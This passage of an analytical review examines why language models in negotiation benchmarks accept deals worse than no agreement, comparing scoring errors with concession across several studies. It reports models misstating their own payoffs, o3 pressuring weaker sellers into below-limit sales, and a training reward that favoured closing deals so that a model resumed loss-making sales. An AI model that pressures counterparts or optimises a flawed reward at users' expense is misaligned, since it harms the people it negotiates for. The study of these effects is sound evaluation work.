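A model that doesn't add up its points hasn't made an arithmetic mistake, but it is relying on a rough impression of what the package is worth, which amounts to a very large σ in the acceptance formula. This still seems to be a calculation error, since a program that looked up the true score would presumably fix it. However, the instruction to total its points may also remind a party that the points matter, so some of the improvement could come from a stronger motive to protect them.

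Qwen 2.5 32B, a mid-sized model from Alibaba, shows the same pattern more strongly. Without the adding instruction in the prompt, it had 9.2% wrong deals and reached agreement in 60% of games. With all steps included, it had 0.3% wrong deals and reached agreement in every game. Careful scoring did not make the parties less willing to agree here, though it may have done so with GPT-4.

Carrasco Pollo and colleagues ran 20 games per model and got much lower rates for several of the same models:

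| Model | García and colleagues | Carrasco Pollo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 14.2% | 11.15% |
| GPT-4o mini | 11.15% | 2.69% |
| Phi-4 | 8.84% | 0.77% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.3% | 0.96% |

The prompt is the most likely reason the two groups' rates for the same model in the same game differ by a factor of seven or more. García and colleagues used the version that had worked best for GPT-4, which in their reconstruction lacks the adding instruction. When they put it back, GPT-4o mini's rate was 2.71%, almost exactly the figure Carrasco Pollo and colleagues reported. The two groups also ran the open models at different levels of numerical precision, but Carrasco Pollo and colleagues compressed theirs more heavily, which should if anything have made the models' arithmetic worse. A published wrong-deal rate therefore describes a model together with a prompt, so comparing models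 across papers is close to meaningless.

In their own runs, Carrasco Pollo and colleagues found very few wrong deals among the stronger models, with 0.58% for GPT-4o. The stronger models also included two, one from Alibaba and one from Meta, that DeepSeek had retrained on the output of its R1 reasoning model. The 32-billion-parameter version had 2.5% wrong deals and 95% agreements, and the 70-billion-parameter version had 0.19% and 90%. García and colleagues measured 48% wrong deals for a 7-billion-parameter model from the same R1 family, which never reached an acceptable deal. Random choice would produce roughly the same rate of wrong deals, given the counts for the four parties above.

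The best dealmakers had almost no wrong deals, but this doesn't show that models refuse to go below their own minimum to reach agreement, because the rules produce part of the pattern. A final proposal below the developer's minimum counts as a failed negotiation, so a developer that gave in at the end would lower its agreement rate. Some models also don't fit the pattern. Mistral Small agreed in 80% of games with 11.15% wrong deals, while Phi-4 agreed in only 25% with 0.77%.

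Carrasco Pollo and colleagues also ran all 16 combinations of four prompt steps on GPT-4o mini and Qwen 2.5 72B, but their results table reports only agreement rates. Dropping the scoring step, which had produced a large gain for GPT-4, did not help either model. GPT-4o mini's rate went from 60% to 55%, and Qwen's stayed at 90%. Across all combinations, Qwen's rate varied only from 80% to 95%, while GPT-4o mini's ranged from 5% to 65% and was highest with no steps.

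### What happens without the other parties

García and colleagues ran a test that bears more directly on concession. They left the developer alone with the game description and had it reason for either one round or six before making its final proposal. Its payoff table and minimum were unchanged, but it had no other negotiators to please. With the prompt that had produced 11.15% wrong deals in the full game, the GPT-4o mini developer produced none when playing alone. Qwen 2.5 32B's rate fell from 9.2% to zero.

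This is what one would expect if the other parties' messages pushed models below their minimum, but the comparison isn't fair. The full-game figure covers six parties, while the solo figure covers only the developer, who starts from its best possible package and has few chances to go wrong. With the all-steps prompt, the solo developer had 2.85% wrong deals against 2.71% in the full game, so playing alone no longer gave an advantage. A fair test would compare the solo developer with the developer's own proposals in the full game.

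Games with a greedy party offer a second, weaker test, because a counterpart that pushes harder should extract more from a model inclined to give in. GPT-4o mini's rate barely changed, from 2.71% in the ordinary game to 2.69% in the greedy one. Qwen's rose from 0.3% to 2.3%, a difference of about five packages.

Differences between scenarios also give little support to the calculation-error explanation. In one alternative game, most parties have preferences on nearly every issue, so their sums contain fewer zeros than in the sports-complex game. GPT-4o mini should have found these sums harder, yet its wrong deals fell from 11.2% to 0.38%. Qwen 2.5 32B had 10.2% in the same game, about the same as in the sports-complex game. Something about the options or the thresholds evidently matters, and it affects the two models differently.

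### Bugs that touch the count

Both groups found other faults in the original software, some of which directly affect wrong deals. The prompts tell a model to put its deal between special tags, but García and colleagues found that the program ignored those tags and searched the whole public answer for options. If a model wrote out the terms in ordinary words, the program could fail to read the deal. The program might also have misread an answer in which a model mentioned a rival's option before making its own offer, though García and colleagues don't report such a case.

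They also found that one part of the evaluation code required a score above the minimum, while the rest accepted a score equal to it. GPT-4, playing the developer, worked up to exactly the minimum of 55, so it would pass under one rule and fail under the other. Correcting the inconsistency changed few results.

The worst fault was a leak of private information. If a model left out the tag that marks its public answer, as small models often did, the program sent its whole output to the other parties, including the scratchpad with its scores and plans. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues fixed this and reran six of the small models. Wrong deals fell for four, for example from 23.64% to 20.14% for Mixtral, and rose for the other two, most sharply for Llama 2 13B, from 17.92% to 25.51%. But the new code abandoned 40% of Llama 2 13B's games and didn't count them, so the model's two figures describe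 different sets of games. Overall, the leak seems to have damaged the negotiations more than it affected the wrong-deal rate.

Another bug inflated the number of agreements but not the number of wrong deals. When the developer's last message contained no readable deal, the program used the developer's most recent readable deal as the final proposal.

### A game in which the models vote

In the sports-complex game, the program votes for the parties, so they never accept a deal themselves. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) has the parties cast their own votes. Five parties, one of which secretly wants the talks to fail, negotiate over five issues with four options each, for 1,024 possible packages. They take turns proposing, and the other four vote on each proposal. The first package that four of the five support becomes the agreement. If no package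 gets that support within 15 rounds, each party receives its own walk-away score.

The study is about whether models learn whom to trust over a series of games, but its baseline without any trust information contains a count of bad deals. Sarker and colleagues ran six configurations, two of them with the model's reasoning mode switched off, so that it answered without a long stretch of thinking beforehand. Each configuration played 200 games. The published percentages translate into whole numbers of games if the rate of below-threshold acceptance is a share of agreements, which gives the following:

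| Model | Agreements in 200 games | Agreements with a below-threshold acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | 94 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning | 83 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, no reasoning | 133 | 61 (45.9%) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, reasoning | 189 | 1 (0.5%) |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, reasoning | 191 | 28 (14.7%) |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, no reasoning | 199 | 135 (67.8%) |

These are actual acceptances, by models released years after GPT-3.5, and the two rates without reasoning are far higher than any that Abdelnabi and colleagues reported for proposals. Part of the difference arises because these rates are per agreement. Four parties have to accept each package, and an agreement is counted if even one of them accepts a deal worse for it than no agreement. If every party did so independently and equally often, a rate of 67.8% per agreement would mean about 25% per party, and 14.7% would mean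 about 4%.

In the main set, only 8 to 10 of the 1,024 packages satisfy all four honest parties, so a careless group will almost certainly accept a deal that is bad for at least one of them. In the sports-complex game, by contrast, 77 of 720 deals are acceptable by the corrected count.

Comparing runs with and without reasoning gives better evidence about the cause. With reasoning, Grok closed 83 deals, all of them sound. Without it, Grok closed 133, of which only 72 were sound. Turning reasoning off cut GPT-5.4 Mini's sound agreements from 163 to 64. The model, payoff tables and role descriptions are the same in both conditions, and only the model's room to work things out before it votes changes. That favours calculation error, or at least a failure to check. The role descriptions don't obviously invite below-threshold deals either, since the more agreeable parties treat a deal as a success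 if it clears their walk-away point and keeps their main priorities.

But reasoning helps with more than arithmetic. A model that thinks at length is also more likely to recall its minimum, notice that a later round might bring a better deal, or decide against accepting just to be agreeable. The models without reasoning also had somewhere to do calculations, since they wrote in a private scratchpad before the others saw their vote. Separating calculation errors from willingness to concede would require comparing the scratchpad totals with the true scores for each vote, or making the model state a score when it accepts, as some later experiments do.

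Gemini's and Grok's clean records with reasoning are slightly less impressive than they look, because two of the four honest parties in the main scenarios are "hard bargainers", instructed to hold out for more than their minimum. Without any trust information, Gemini's hard bargainers rejected 72% of the proposals that cleared their own walk-away point, and Grok's rejected 81%. A model that holds out for more than its minimum can misjudge a package by several points and still never accept a bad one. These rejections don't count as errors, because the models were following instructions. In one printed scratchpad, a party scores a deal at 77, notes that it gets 67 without a deal, and rejects the offer because it doesn't trust the proposer.

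After each game the parties rated one another, and in later games they accepted 46% to 58% of the adequate offers from proposers they trusted, against 18% to 42% of those from proposers they distrusted. But Sarker and colleagues found in the scratchpads of Gemini and Grok that trust never led a party to accept an offer below its walk-away point. If willingness to concede came from wanting to please a trusted partner, the scratchpads should have shown some sign of it. However, the scratchpad analysis covers only these two models in reasoning mode, and they made no bad agreements in the baseline either. Sarker and colleagues excluded the non-reasoning models from the main trust experiments because those models accepted so many deals below their walk-away points.

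## How accurately models score a deal

To test whether a wrong total leads a model to accept a bad deal, researchers have to ask the model for its total and check it. The groups that ran the scorable games didn't do this. Other researchers did, and they found that many models misstate what a deal is worth to them, some nearly every time. It is harder to establish whether those mistakes cause the bad deals.

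### Scoring a deal without bargaining

Kwon, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Effective Negotiators?*, gave transcripts of negotiations between people to six models from 2022 and 2023, and asked the models questions from one party's point of view. In some of the transcripts, two campers divide packages of food, water and firewood. Each camper has a private value for each kind of package, and a deal's total for a camper is the combined value of the packages that camper gets. If food is worth 5 points, water 4 and firewood 3, a camper who gets two packages of food and one of water has 14 points.

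Some questions could be answered from the instructions alone, such as how many items there were or the most points the party could get. GPT-4 averaged 81% on these, and GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B scored above 70%, though Kwon and colleagues point out that a simple program would have got every one right. Other questions, asked after the whole conversation, were about what the two sides had agreed and what it was worth. GPT-4 scored 65.3% on these, and most of the other models did only slightly better than always giving the most common answer. An expert would score nearly 100%, because every test conversation ended in an unambiguous deal.

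GPT-4's lower score on finished deals may not reflect bad arithmetic, because it first had to work out from the conversation who got what. A model that misread the terms would fail even if it then added perfectly. Kwon and colleagues found that asking the models to write out their steps helped on tasks that included totalling a finished deal. Scoring a deal involved no decision, so the scores measure how well these old models understood a deal, not what they would have accepted.

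### Scoring offers during a game

*GAMEBoT* (Lin, Roberts and colleagues, 2025) had 17 models play eight games against one another, including a negotiation. Two players divide a pool of three kinds of item, and each player's private values for the whole pool add up to 30. On its turn, a model accepts the opponent's last proposal or makes a new one. After eight rounds, the game has a 20% chance of ending in each further round, and if it ends without a deal, both players get 0. The prompt tells the model to write down what the opponent's proposal and its own new proposal are worth to it, and a program checks both numbers.

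| Model | Valued the opponent's offer correctly | Valued its own proposal correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 55% | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 45% | 36% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 46% |
| GPT-4 | 40% | 47% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36% | 54% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 20% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9% | 5% |

These are poor results for sums that need three small multiplications and two additions. But some failures may be missing numbers rather than wrong ones, because the program looks for the value in a fixed format. In a later test on Connect Four, Lin and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 tied o1-preview 8 to 8, but its intermediate answers scored 0.18 against o1-preview's 0.85, largely because it often failed to state them as the prompt required.

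More accurate scoring didn't always lead to better bargaining. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best results of the 17 models in the negotiation game, although it valued the opponent's offers correctly much less often than GPT-4o mini did.

In one printed exchange between these two models, GPT-4o mini both miscalculated an offer and gave a reason to concede. The pool held two of the first item, two of the second and five of the third, worth 9, 1 and 2 points each to GPT-4o mini. Claude offered it one of the first, one of the second and two of the third, worth 9 + 1 + 4 = 14 points. GPT-4o mini accepted and gave the value as 23, well above the minimum of 15 that the prompt suggests. It probably misread the quantity of the first item, since two units would have made the total 18 + 1 + 4 = 23. It also wrote that the game was now at risk of ending and that refusing might lead to no agreement. It might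 well have accepted the offer knowing it was worth 14, which would have been sensible under the rules because failing to agree scored 0.

In this game, failing to agree pays 0 and no item has a negative value, so no deal can be worse than no agreement. Lin and colleagues therefore measured scoring errors where those errors can't lead a model to accept such a deal.

In their poker game, by contrast, GPT-4o correctly identified the odds of winning with its starting hand 95% of the time, but it often folded when it could have stayed in for free, even though the prompt warned against this. An accurate estimate evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will act on it.

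### Scenarios and measures in *PieArena*

*PieArena* is the only large test so far that records both the payoff a model reports and whether its deal beat its alternative to a deal. Zhu and colleagues ranked 13 models on three scenarios. In Hire Talent, a recruiter and a job candidate settle seven issues, including sums of money (salary and bonuses) and choices from a menu, such as the start date and the location. In IP License, an inventor and a firm agree on an upfront payment and a bonus that the firm pays only if a regulator approves the invention. In Service Quote, a homeowner and a contractor negotiate one price.

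A model in IP License has to multiply as well as add, because each side has its own private estimate of the chance of approval. Suppose a contract pays $2 million upfront and a $10 million bonus on approval. An inventor who thinks approval is 60% likely values the contract at 2 + 0.6 × 10 = $8 million. A firm that puts the chance at 10% expects to pay 2 + 0.1 × 10 = $3 million.

Every model played every other model six times in each role, which makes 144 games per model in each scenario, each lasting up to six rounds. After a deal with several issues, each side reports its own payoff. Computation accuracy is the share of these reports that match the true payoff exactly:

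accuracy = share of deals with û = u(ω*)

where ω* is the agreed deal, u(ω*) its true value to the party and û the value the party reports. A report that is off by one point counts as wrong.

BATNA compliance is the share of deals worth at least as much to a party as its alternative, u(ω*) ≥ b. Zhu and colleagues' formula requires this of both sides, but their summary of the measures mentions only the party's own alternative. The results fit the summary's definition. Eight models have perfect compliance in the multi-issue games, although each played 96 of those games against the four models that most often accepted deals worse than their BATNAs. Under the formula, such a deal would count against both sides, and at least one of the eight would probably have been in such a deal.

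### The least accurate models make the bad deals

With no extra help from the researchers, which Zhu and colleagues call base mode, the 13 models performed as follows:

| Model | Reported its payoff correctly | At or above BATNA, several issues | At or above BATNA, single price |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0% | 100% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.6% | 100% | 100% |
| o4-mini (high effort) | 95.8% | 99.6% | 100% |
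| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Grok-4 | 93.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Grok-3 mini | 80.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Grok-4.1 Fast | 80.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.0% | 100% | 100% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 44.8% | 93.0% | 99.1% |
| Grok-3 | 15.3% | 97.0% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.0% | 96.1% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.4% | 96.8% | 100% |

If the two measures were unrelated, the same four models would rank at the bottom on both by chance once in 715 times. The deal and compliance rates together imply that these four made about 42 bad deals out of roughly 1,000 deals covering several issues, while the other nine models together made one.

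When negotiating only a single price, the same four models made one bad deal out of about 515. At their multi-issue rate, they would have made about 21. Both settings had six rounds and left a model with only its alternative if it reached no deal, so a general urge to close deals should have produced bad deals in the single-price setting too. The difference was that the model had only one number to compare with its limit. This is the best evidence in *PieArena* that the bad deals come from scoring errors.

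The scenarios also differ in how close the typical deal comes to a party's walk-away point, which weakens the comparison between them. To rank the models, Zhu and colleagues fit a curve to each side's share of the surplus, with a separate precision κ for each scenario. When the average share is one half, the standard deviation of the shares is ½/√(1 + κ). They estimate κ at 2.3 for Hire Talent and 11.9 for Service Quote, which gives standard deviations of about 0.28 and 0.14. More deals in Hire Talent therefore leave one side with almost nothing above its alternative, so a small error or concession would be enough to push it below. The published compliance rates combine Hire Talent with IP License, where κ is 10.8, so they can't show whether the bad deals cluster in Hire Talent.

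Results for o4-mini also support the arithmetic explanation. It was the worst bargainer in the multi-issue games, taking an average of 36.5% of the surplus, but it reported its payoff correctly 95.8% of the time and accepted a deal worse than its BATNA only once in about 261 deals.

Reasoning at length before answering is a likelier explanation than model generation for the jump in accuracy that Zhu and colleagues found from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 and from Grok-3 to Grok-4, though they call the jump generational. They also tested o4-mini, which reasons at length, and its accuracy was 95.8%, compared with 5.4% for GPT-4.1, which doesn't. The versions they tested of these two models are dated only two days apart in April 2025. Sarker and colleagues also found large differences when they switched reasoning off in the same model. It is still unclear whether GPT-4.1 accepts bad deals because of its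 arithmetic or because it acts without much thought.

### How 5% accuracy fits with 97% compliance

GPT-4.1 reported its payoff correctly after about 15 of its 278 multi-issue deals, but only 9 of the 278 were worse than its alternative. Miscalculating the payoff does no harm if the deal is far enough above that alternative, and the scale of the payoffs suggests that most of these deals were.

In Hire Talent, where Zhu and colleagues also had business-school students bargain against GPT-5, the two sides' combined surplus averaged about 51,000 points, and GPT-5's share averaged about 22,700. A 3,000-point mistake would not have changed whether a typical deal was worth taking.

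A rough calculation shows how large the errors would have to be. Suppose the offers a model receives are spread evenly on both sides of its walk-away point, up to a distance R above it, and its scoring errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The share of its accepted deals that are below the line is then about

σ / (R √(2π)) ≈ 0.4 σ/R

With R = 51,000 and σ = 4,000 this is 3.1%, close to GPT-4.1's 3.2%. A model could therefore miscalculate almost every deal by a few thousand points, in a game where deals are worth tens of thousands, and still make bad deals as rarely as GPT-4.1 did. A model with perfect arithmetic that knowingly accepted up to 1,600 points less than its alternative would also make about 3% bad deals, so either cause could explain the overall rate.

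The formula depends on the size of the errors, which the accuracy figure doesn't measure. ERNIE 4.5, the most accurate of the four weak models, may have had the most bad deals because its errors were larger, though less frequent. It also got the smallest share of the surplus of the four, 42.4%, which probably put more of its deals close to the value of no agreement. Zhu and colleagues recorded the signed error of each report, û − u(ω*), but their tables of model behavior give only the share of exact matches. GPT-4.1's accuracy of 5% looks low for ordinary mistakes. The signed errors would also show whether it made a consistent error instead, such as leaving out one issue or reporting its gain over the BATNA rather than its total payoff.

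A model reports its payoff when the deal closes, so it may have accepted on a rough impression and calculated the payoff afterwards. In that case, the report is evidence of how well the model can score a deal, but only indirect evidence of what it believed when it accepted.

### What planning prompts changed

Zhu and colleagues reran all the games in a "pro mode" that adds two private steps before each message. The model keeps a summary of the talks, including each side's offers, the best package the opponent has proposed, and guesses about the opponent's priorities and limits. It also writes a plan for the round. Neither step requires the model to total its own points. The summary has sections for what the opponent values and can't accept but none for the model's own payoffs, and the plan has the model accept an offer that "meets acceptance criteria" without defining those criteria.

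If a model's bad deals came only from arithmetic errors, we would expect them to vary with its accuracy, but in several models they didn't. The numbers of bad deals in the table are calculated from the published deal and compliance rates in the multi-issue games.

| Model | Accuracy, base → pro | Compliance, base → pro | Bad deals, base → pro | Share of surplus, base → pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
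| GPT-4.1 | 5.4% → 5.0% | 96.8% → 89.6% | 9 → 29 | 46.2% → 41.0% |
| Grok-3 | 15.3% → 14.7% | 97.0% → 94.3% | 8 → 14 | 50.1% → 57.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.0% → 7.3% | 96.1% → 95.3% | 9 → 11 | 47.1% → 44.5% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 44.8% → 33.0% | 93.0% → 98.2% | 16 → 4 | 42.4% → 53.1% |
| o4-mini | 95.8% → 83.5% | 99.6% → 96.8% | 1 → 8 | 36.5% → 30.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.0% → 56.8% | 100% → 98.5% | 0 → 4 | 53.6% → 46.0% |

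The prompts raised the number of bad deals across the 13 models from 43 to about 76. This fits the arithmetic explanation for o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose accuracy also fell. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the extra text overloads weaker models, which already have to keep track of a long scenario, the scoring rules and the conversation.

The results for GPT-4.1 and ERNIE 4.5 are hard to explain by calculation errors. GPT-4.1 closed as many deals as before and was just as inaccurate, but its bad deals tripled. ERNIE got its payoff wrong more often but made a quarter as many bad deals. Both changes in bad deals look too large to be chance, though the counts are too small to put much weight on the exact ratios.

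ERNIE's result is easier to explain. With the planning prompts, its share of the surplus rose by more than 10 percentage points, so its typical deal was further above the value of no agreement, and a wrong total was less likely to make it accept a deal below that value. The prompts seem to have made ERNIE a tougher bargainer. This change in disposition affected how much it gained over no agreement, but perhaps had nothing to do with any willingness to accept less.

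The same reasoning explains some of GPT-4.1's result, since its share fell by 5 points, but it probably doesn't explain why its bad deals tripled. Grok-3 doesn't fit the pattern, because its share rose and its bad deals still went from 8 to 14, though that rise is small enough to be chance. GPT-4.1's arithmetic may also have gotten worse. Its accuracy was already only 5%, so its errors could have doubled in size without changing that figure. The unchanged accuracy is therefore weaker evidence against the arithmetic explanation than it seems.

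With the planning prompts, GPT-4.1 also gave away more in the price haggling of Service Quote, where its share fell from 52.0% to 46.4%, but it made no bad deals in about 135. With the prompts, all 13 models complied every time in that game. If the prompts had made GPT-4.1 willing to accept less than its alternative, a few such deals should have turned up there too. Most likely, the prompts made GPT-4.1 more generous, and in the multi-issue games it couldn't tell when it had conceded too much. The bad deals would then need both a willingness to concede and errors in scoring, much like the earlier case of the model that arrives at 55 and will go 2 points under.

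### Models that never reached the comparison

In the screening mentioned earlier, Zhu and colleagues started with 326 models and dropped the 94 that didn't respond reliably. Each of the remaining 232 then played six games against itself in Site Purchase, where a buyer insists on full freedom to use a site and the seller will sell only if its current use continues. The two could agree on a price, but no price makes up for losing either condition, so the right result is no deal. Only 149 models ended all six games without a deal.

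The other 83 made a deal at least once in a game that needs no arithmetic. This is the closest *PieArena* comes to direct evidence that models agree for the sake of agreeing. But it doesn't show that they knew the deal was bad, because a model may have thought money could settle the condition on the site's use. That would be a misunderstanding, like believing that having no deal is worth 0.

The 149 models then played six games against themselves in another job negotiation, and the 20 that stayed in were those whose games all ended in matching terms, within the rules, and above the BATNA for both sides. It isn't clear how many of the other 129 failed because of a bad deal, since mismatched terms were enough to fail. Six games give 12 chances to go below a BATNA, so a model that does so in 3% of cases passes this part about 69% of the time, and one that does so in 20% of cases passes about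 7%. The test therefore let through models like GPT-4.1 and removed nearly all those with a serious problem.

After removing near-duplicates and models they couldn't run at scale, Zhu and colleagues added frontier models as companies released them. The newest is GPT-5.2, from December 2025, so the table doesn't show how models released in 2026 would perform.

### What links a wrong total to a bad deal

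Zhu and colleagues suggest a "deal-closing bias" as a reason for the bad deals, but they didn't test it, and their deal rates give it little support. ERNIE 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the two least compliant models, also reached the fewest agreements, in about 80% of their multi-issue games. GPT-5.2 reached the most, 97.6%, and made no bad deals in those games. However, a negotiation also counts as failed if the two sides submit different terms, and only 67.5% of ERNIE's multi-issue outputs were in the required format, so some of its failures were probably errors in reporting the terms.

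A statistical analysis of the multi-issue deals relates one side's share of the surplus to the differences between the two sides in accuracy, lying, formatting and reputation. A side that reported its payoff correctly when the other didn't got 0.04 percentage points more of the surplus, which is effectively nothing (p = 0.96). This result can't explain why models accept deals worse than no agreement, because the analysis covers only the 3,270 deals in which both sides ended strictly above their BATNAs. The published deal rates imply about 3,400 deals in the two modes together, so the analysis leaves out roughly 130, and about 119 of those are the bad deals.

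The analysis also adjusts for which models are playing, so it mostly compares each model with itself on different occasions. GPT-4.1 was almost always wrong and GPT-5.2 was always right, so even among the good deals there is little variation for estimating an effect of accuracy.

Its finding on reputation is more suggestive. Another language model read each transcript and rated each side's integrity, reliability, reciprocity, collaboration and conduct. Sides rated higher than their opponents got less of the surplus, about 1.8 percentage points less for a typical difference in ratings. Perhaps agreeable models concede more, but the judge could equally be giving higher ratings to whoever concedes. Either way, the finding concerns deals that were good for both sides.

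The missing step is to match the two measures deal by deal, recording the party's true payoff and the payoff it reported for each of the roughly 119 bad deals. If GPT-4.1 reported more than its BATNA in nearly all of its 29 bad deals with the planning prompts, miscalculation would be the leading explanation. If it often reported a payoff below its BATNA, it had correctly scored those deals as worse than no agreement, at least by the time they closed. GPT-4.1's low accuracy doesn't predict which pattern would appear, because a reported payoff can be wrong and still be below the BATNA.

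## Bargaining over a single price

The four *PieArena* models that could rarely state their own payoff almost never went below their BATNA when they haggled over one price. Two larger studies of price-only bargaining allow a more general version of that comparison. If a seller's limit is $900 and a buyer offers $850, the seller only has to compare the two numbers, with no payoff table to read and nothing to add up. In the acceptance formula, σ shrinks almost to zero, so a model with no concession margin should accept nearly everything above its limit and nearly nothing below it.

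If a model still sells for $850, the remaining explanations are a wrong comparison, a knowing concession or a misunderstood role. For example, it may treat $850 as better than nothing, when without a deal it would keep an item worth $900 to it. A mistaken belief about the payoff from no deal is less likely to cause bad deals here, because that payoff really is 0 in a price game, and a deal beyond the limit is worth less than 0.

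### Fifteen thousand price negotiations

In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) had five models bargain over consumer goods. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, over the same 600 listings. Each negotiation lasted up to ten rounds. In 400 of the listings, some price suited both sides. In the other 200, the seller's minimum price was above the buyer's maximum, so any deal left at least one of them worse off than no deal. In one example from the paper, the buyer of a used laptop can pay at most $850 and the seller needs $1,100, so one of them should quit.

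The design makes confusion unlikely. The models made and accepted offers through software commands, so the program always had a record of which price was binding. Each model's prompt also included instructions to identify the price on offer, recall its limit, calculate its gain and only then decide, and the model had private space to do so.

| Model | Buyer over limit, good price exists | Seller under limit, good price exists | Buyer over limit, no good price | Seller under limit, no good price |
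|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.45% | 0.70% | 0.10% | 0.60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.20% | 0.10% | 0.40% | 1.90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.10% | 0% | 0% | 0.70% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.25% | 0.10% | 0.20% | 2.30% |
| o3 | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.10% | 0% |

These percentages come to 40 violations in the 10,000 negotiations where a good price existed (0.4%) and 63 in the 5,000 where none did (1.3%). A model in the second group has to choose between closing a deal and keeping to its limit, so the higher rate looks like a wish to agree. But almost all of the increase comes from one buyer, OpenAI's o3:

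| Seller | Sales below its limit to o3 (200 negotiations) | Sales below its limit to all other buyers (800 negotiations) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 23 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1 | 5 |
| o3 | 0 | 0 |

Excluding the games with o3 as buyer, the rate is 0.4% where a good price existed and 0.3% where none did. The sellers had the same reasons to want a deal in those games, and they walked away almost every time.

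As a seller, GPT-4.1 accepted prices below its limit 23 times when o3 was the buyer and never with the other buyers. Calculation errors can't easily explain this difference, because a seller that sometimes misjudged whether 850 was below 900 would do so with any buyer. Bergemann and colleagues conclude that o3 pressured weaker sellers into irrational deals, as we would expect if those sellers were willing to concede.

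Alternatively, o3 may have kept talking where other buyers quit, giving the sellers more chances to make a mistake. Its messages may also have confused them about what they were agreeing to. The offer command lets a party attach a "side offer" to its price, and the prompt encourages models to explore bonuses and bundles, but the program scores only the price. A seller that accepted a low price because o3 promised something extra would therefore count as breaking its limit, even if it thought the whole package was worth accepting.

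Market prices don't explain the sellers' mistakes either. The models could look up an item's past prices, and the experimenters always set the seller's limit between 60% and 90% of the lowest one. When no price was within both sides' limits, the buyer's limit was lower still, so both were below every past price. This should have made selling under the limit look especially bad to sellers, and paying just over the limit look like a bargain to buyers. Yet sellers broke their limits 55 times in those 5,000 negotiations, and buyers only 8 times.

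### Cheap items and expensive ones

Bergemann and colleagues also divided the items into five groups by the model's own limit. If violations came from trouble with longer numbers, they should become more common as prices rise. If models gave way by a fixed number of dollars, violations should be most common on cheap items, where there is usually less room between the two limits. Neither pattern appears. The rate, counting violations by either side, stays below 2% in every group. DeepSeek V3 has the highest rates, and when it sells, they are 1.25%, 0.25%, 1.51%, 1.75% and 1.00% from the cheapest items to the most expensive. Each figure comes from about 400 negotiations, so 1.75% is seven deals. The breakdown covers only games where a good price existed, and violations in those games were too rare to show much of a trend.

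The price level did affect how much the models conceded within their limits. As a buyer, Gemini 2.5 Flash kept 17% of the available gain on the cheapest items and 30% on the most expensive. Its average of 24% was the lowest of any buyer, but it paid more than its limit in only 0.2% of the negotiations where a good price existed.

*LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reports a more extreme case in a house sale where the seller needed at least $225,000 and the buyer could pay up to $235,000. Each of four small OpenAI models played 100 games against itself. The median price was exactly $225,000 for GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini, while people given the same task settled at $230,000. At least half of those two models' deals therefore left the seller with no gain or a loss. The paper doesn't report how many deals fell below the seller's limit, so some may have. The sellers often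 revealed their minimum early, which gave the buyers little reason to offer more. A seller that always settles at its limit has a margin of 0 in the acceptance formula, however generous it looks.

### What training changed

Bergemann and colleagues then trained two small open models from Alibaba, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B, in two stages. The models first imitated negotiations that DeepSeek-R1 had played against itself. Then, in reinforcement learning, they bargained against GPT-4.1 and received a reward for each result. In the table, the first figure in each pair is against GPT-4.1 and the second is against o3-mini, which the models had not faced in training.

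| Model as seller | Deals closed, good price exists | Sold below its limit, no good price |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, untrained | 80.0% / 70.3% | 4.0% / 4.0% |
| 8B, after imitation | 70.3% / 56.5% | 0.5% / 0.25% |
| 8B, after reinforcement | 78.3% / 68.5% | 4.0% / 6.5% |
| 14B, untrained | 97.3% / 94.5% | 0% / 0.25% |
| 14B, after imitation | 49.3% / 41.0% | 0.25% / 0.25% |
| 14B, after reinforcement | 99.0% / 95.5% | 0.25% / 0% |

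The 8B model's violations fell by a factor of eight or more and then came back. Reinforcement on bargaining games is unlikely to have made the model worse at telling which of two prices is larger, so the return suggests a change in what it was inclined to do. The reward explains this change. Part of it is the share of the available gain that the model captures, which is 0 both when the seller walks away and when it sells at a loss. The training method compares eight attempts at the same negotiation. When no good price exists, this part of the reward is 0 for all eight, so it doesn't favor walking away. In the other negotiations, closing a deal usually earns some of this reward, and walking away never does. The formal definition of the game sets the payoff of a deal beyond the limit at minus infinity, but the reward didn't include that penalty.

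The fall in violations after imitation is harder to interpret, because DeepSeek-R1's examples may have taught the 8B model either to hold out or to check its limit before answering. An appendix also describes violations above 30% early in reinforcement, which is odd because the models had just finished the imitation stage with measured rates of 1.25% or less.

The 14B model's results are evidence against the idea that eagerness to close a deal is enough to cause violations. Reinforcement learning raised the share of good deals it closed as a seller against GPT-4.1 from 49% to 99%, yet the model still almost never sold below its limit when no good price existed. The 8B model closed fewer deals and broke its limit far more often. Bergemann and colleagues trained only two models, so the difference could come from size or from something else in how Alibaba built them.

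The untrained 8B model also accepted bad deals more often as a seller than as a buyer. It sold below its limit in 4% of the negotiations with no good price but paid above its limit in only 0.13%, although comparing a price with the limit is equally easy in both roles. If the seller mistook its limit for a maximum, it should also have turned down good prices above that limit. This could be tested by checking the offers it rejected.

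### Over budget and below cost

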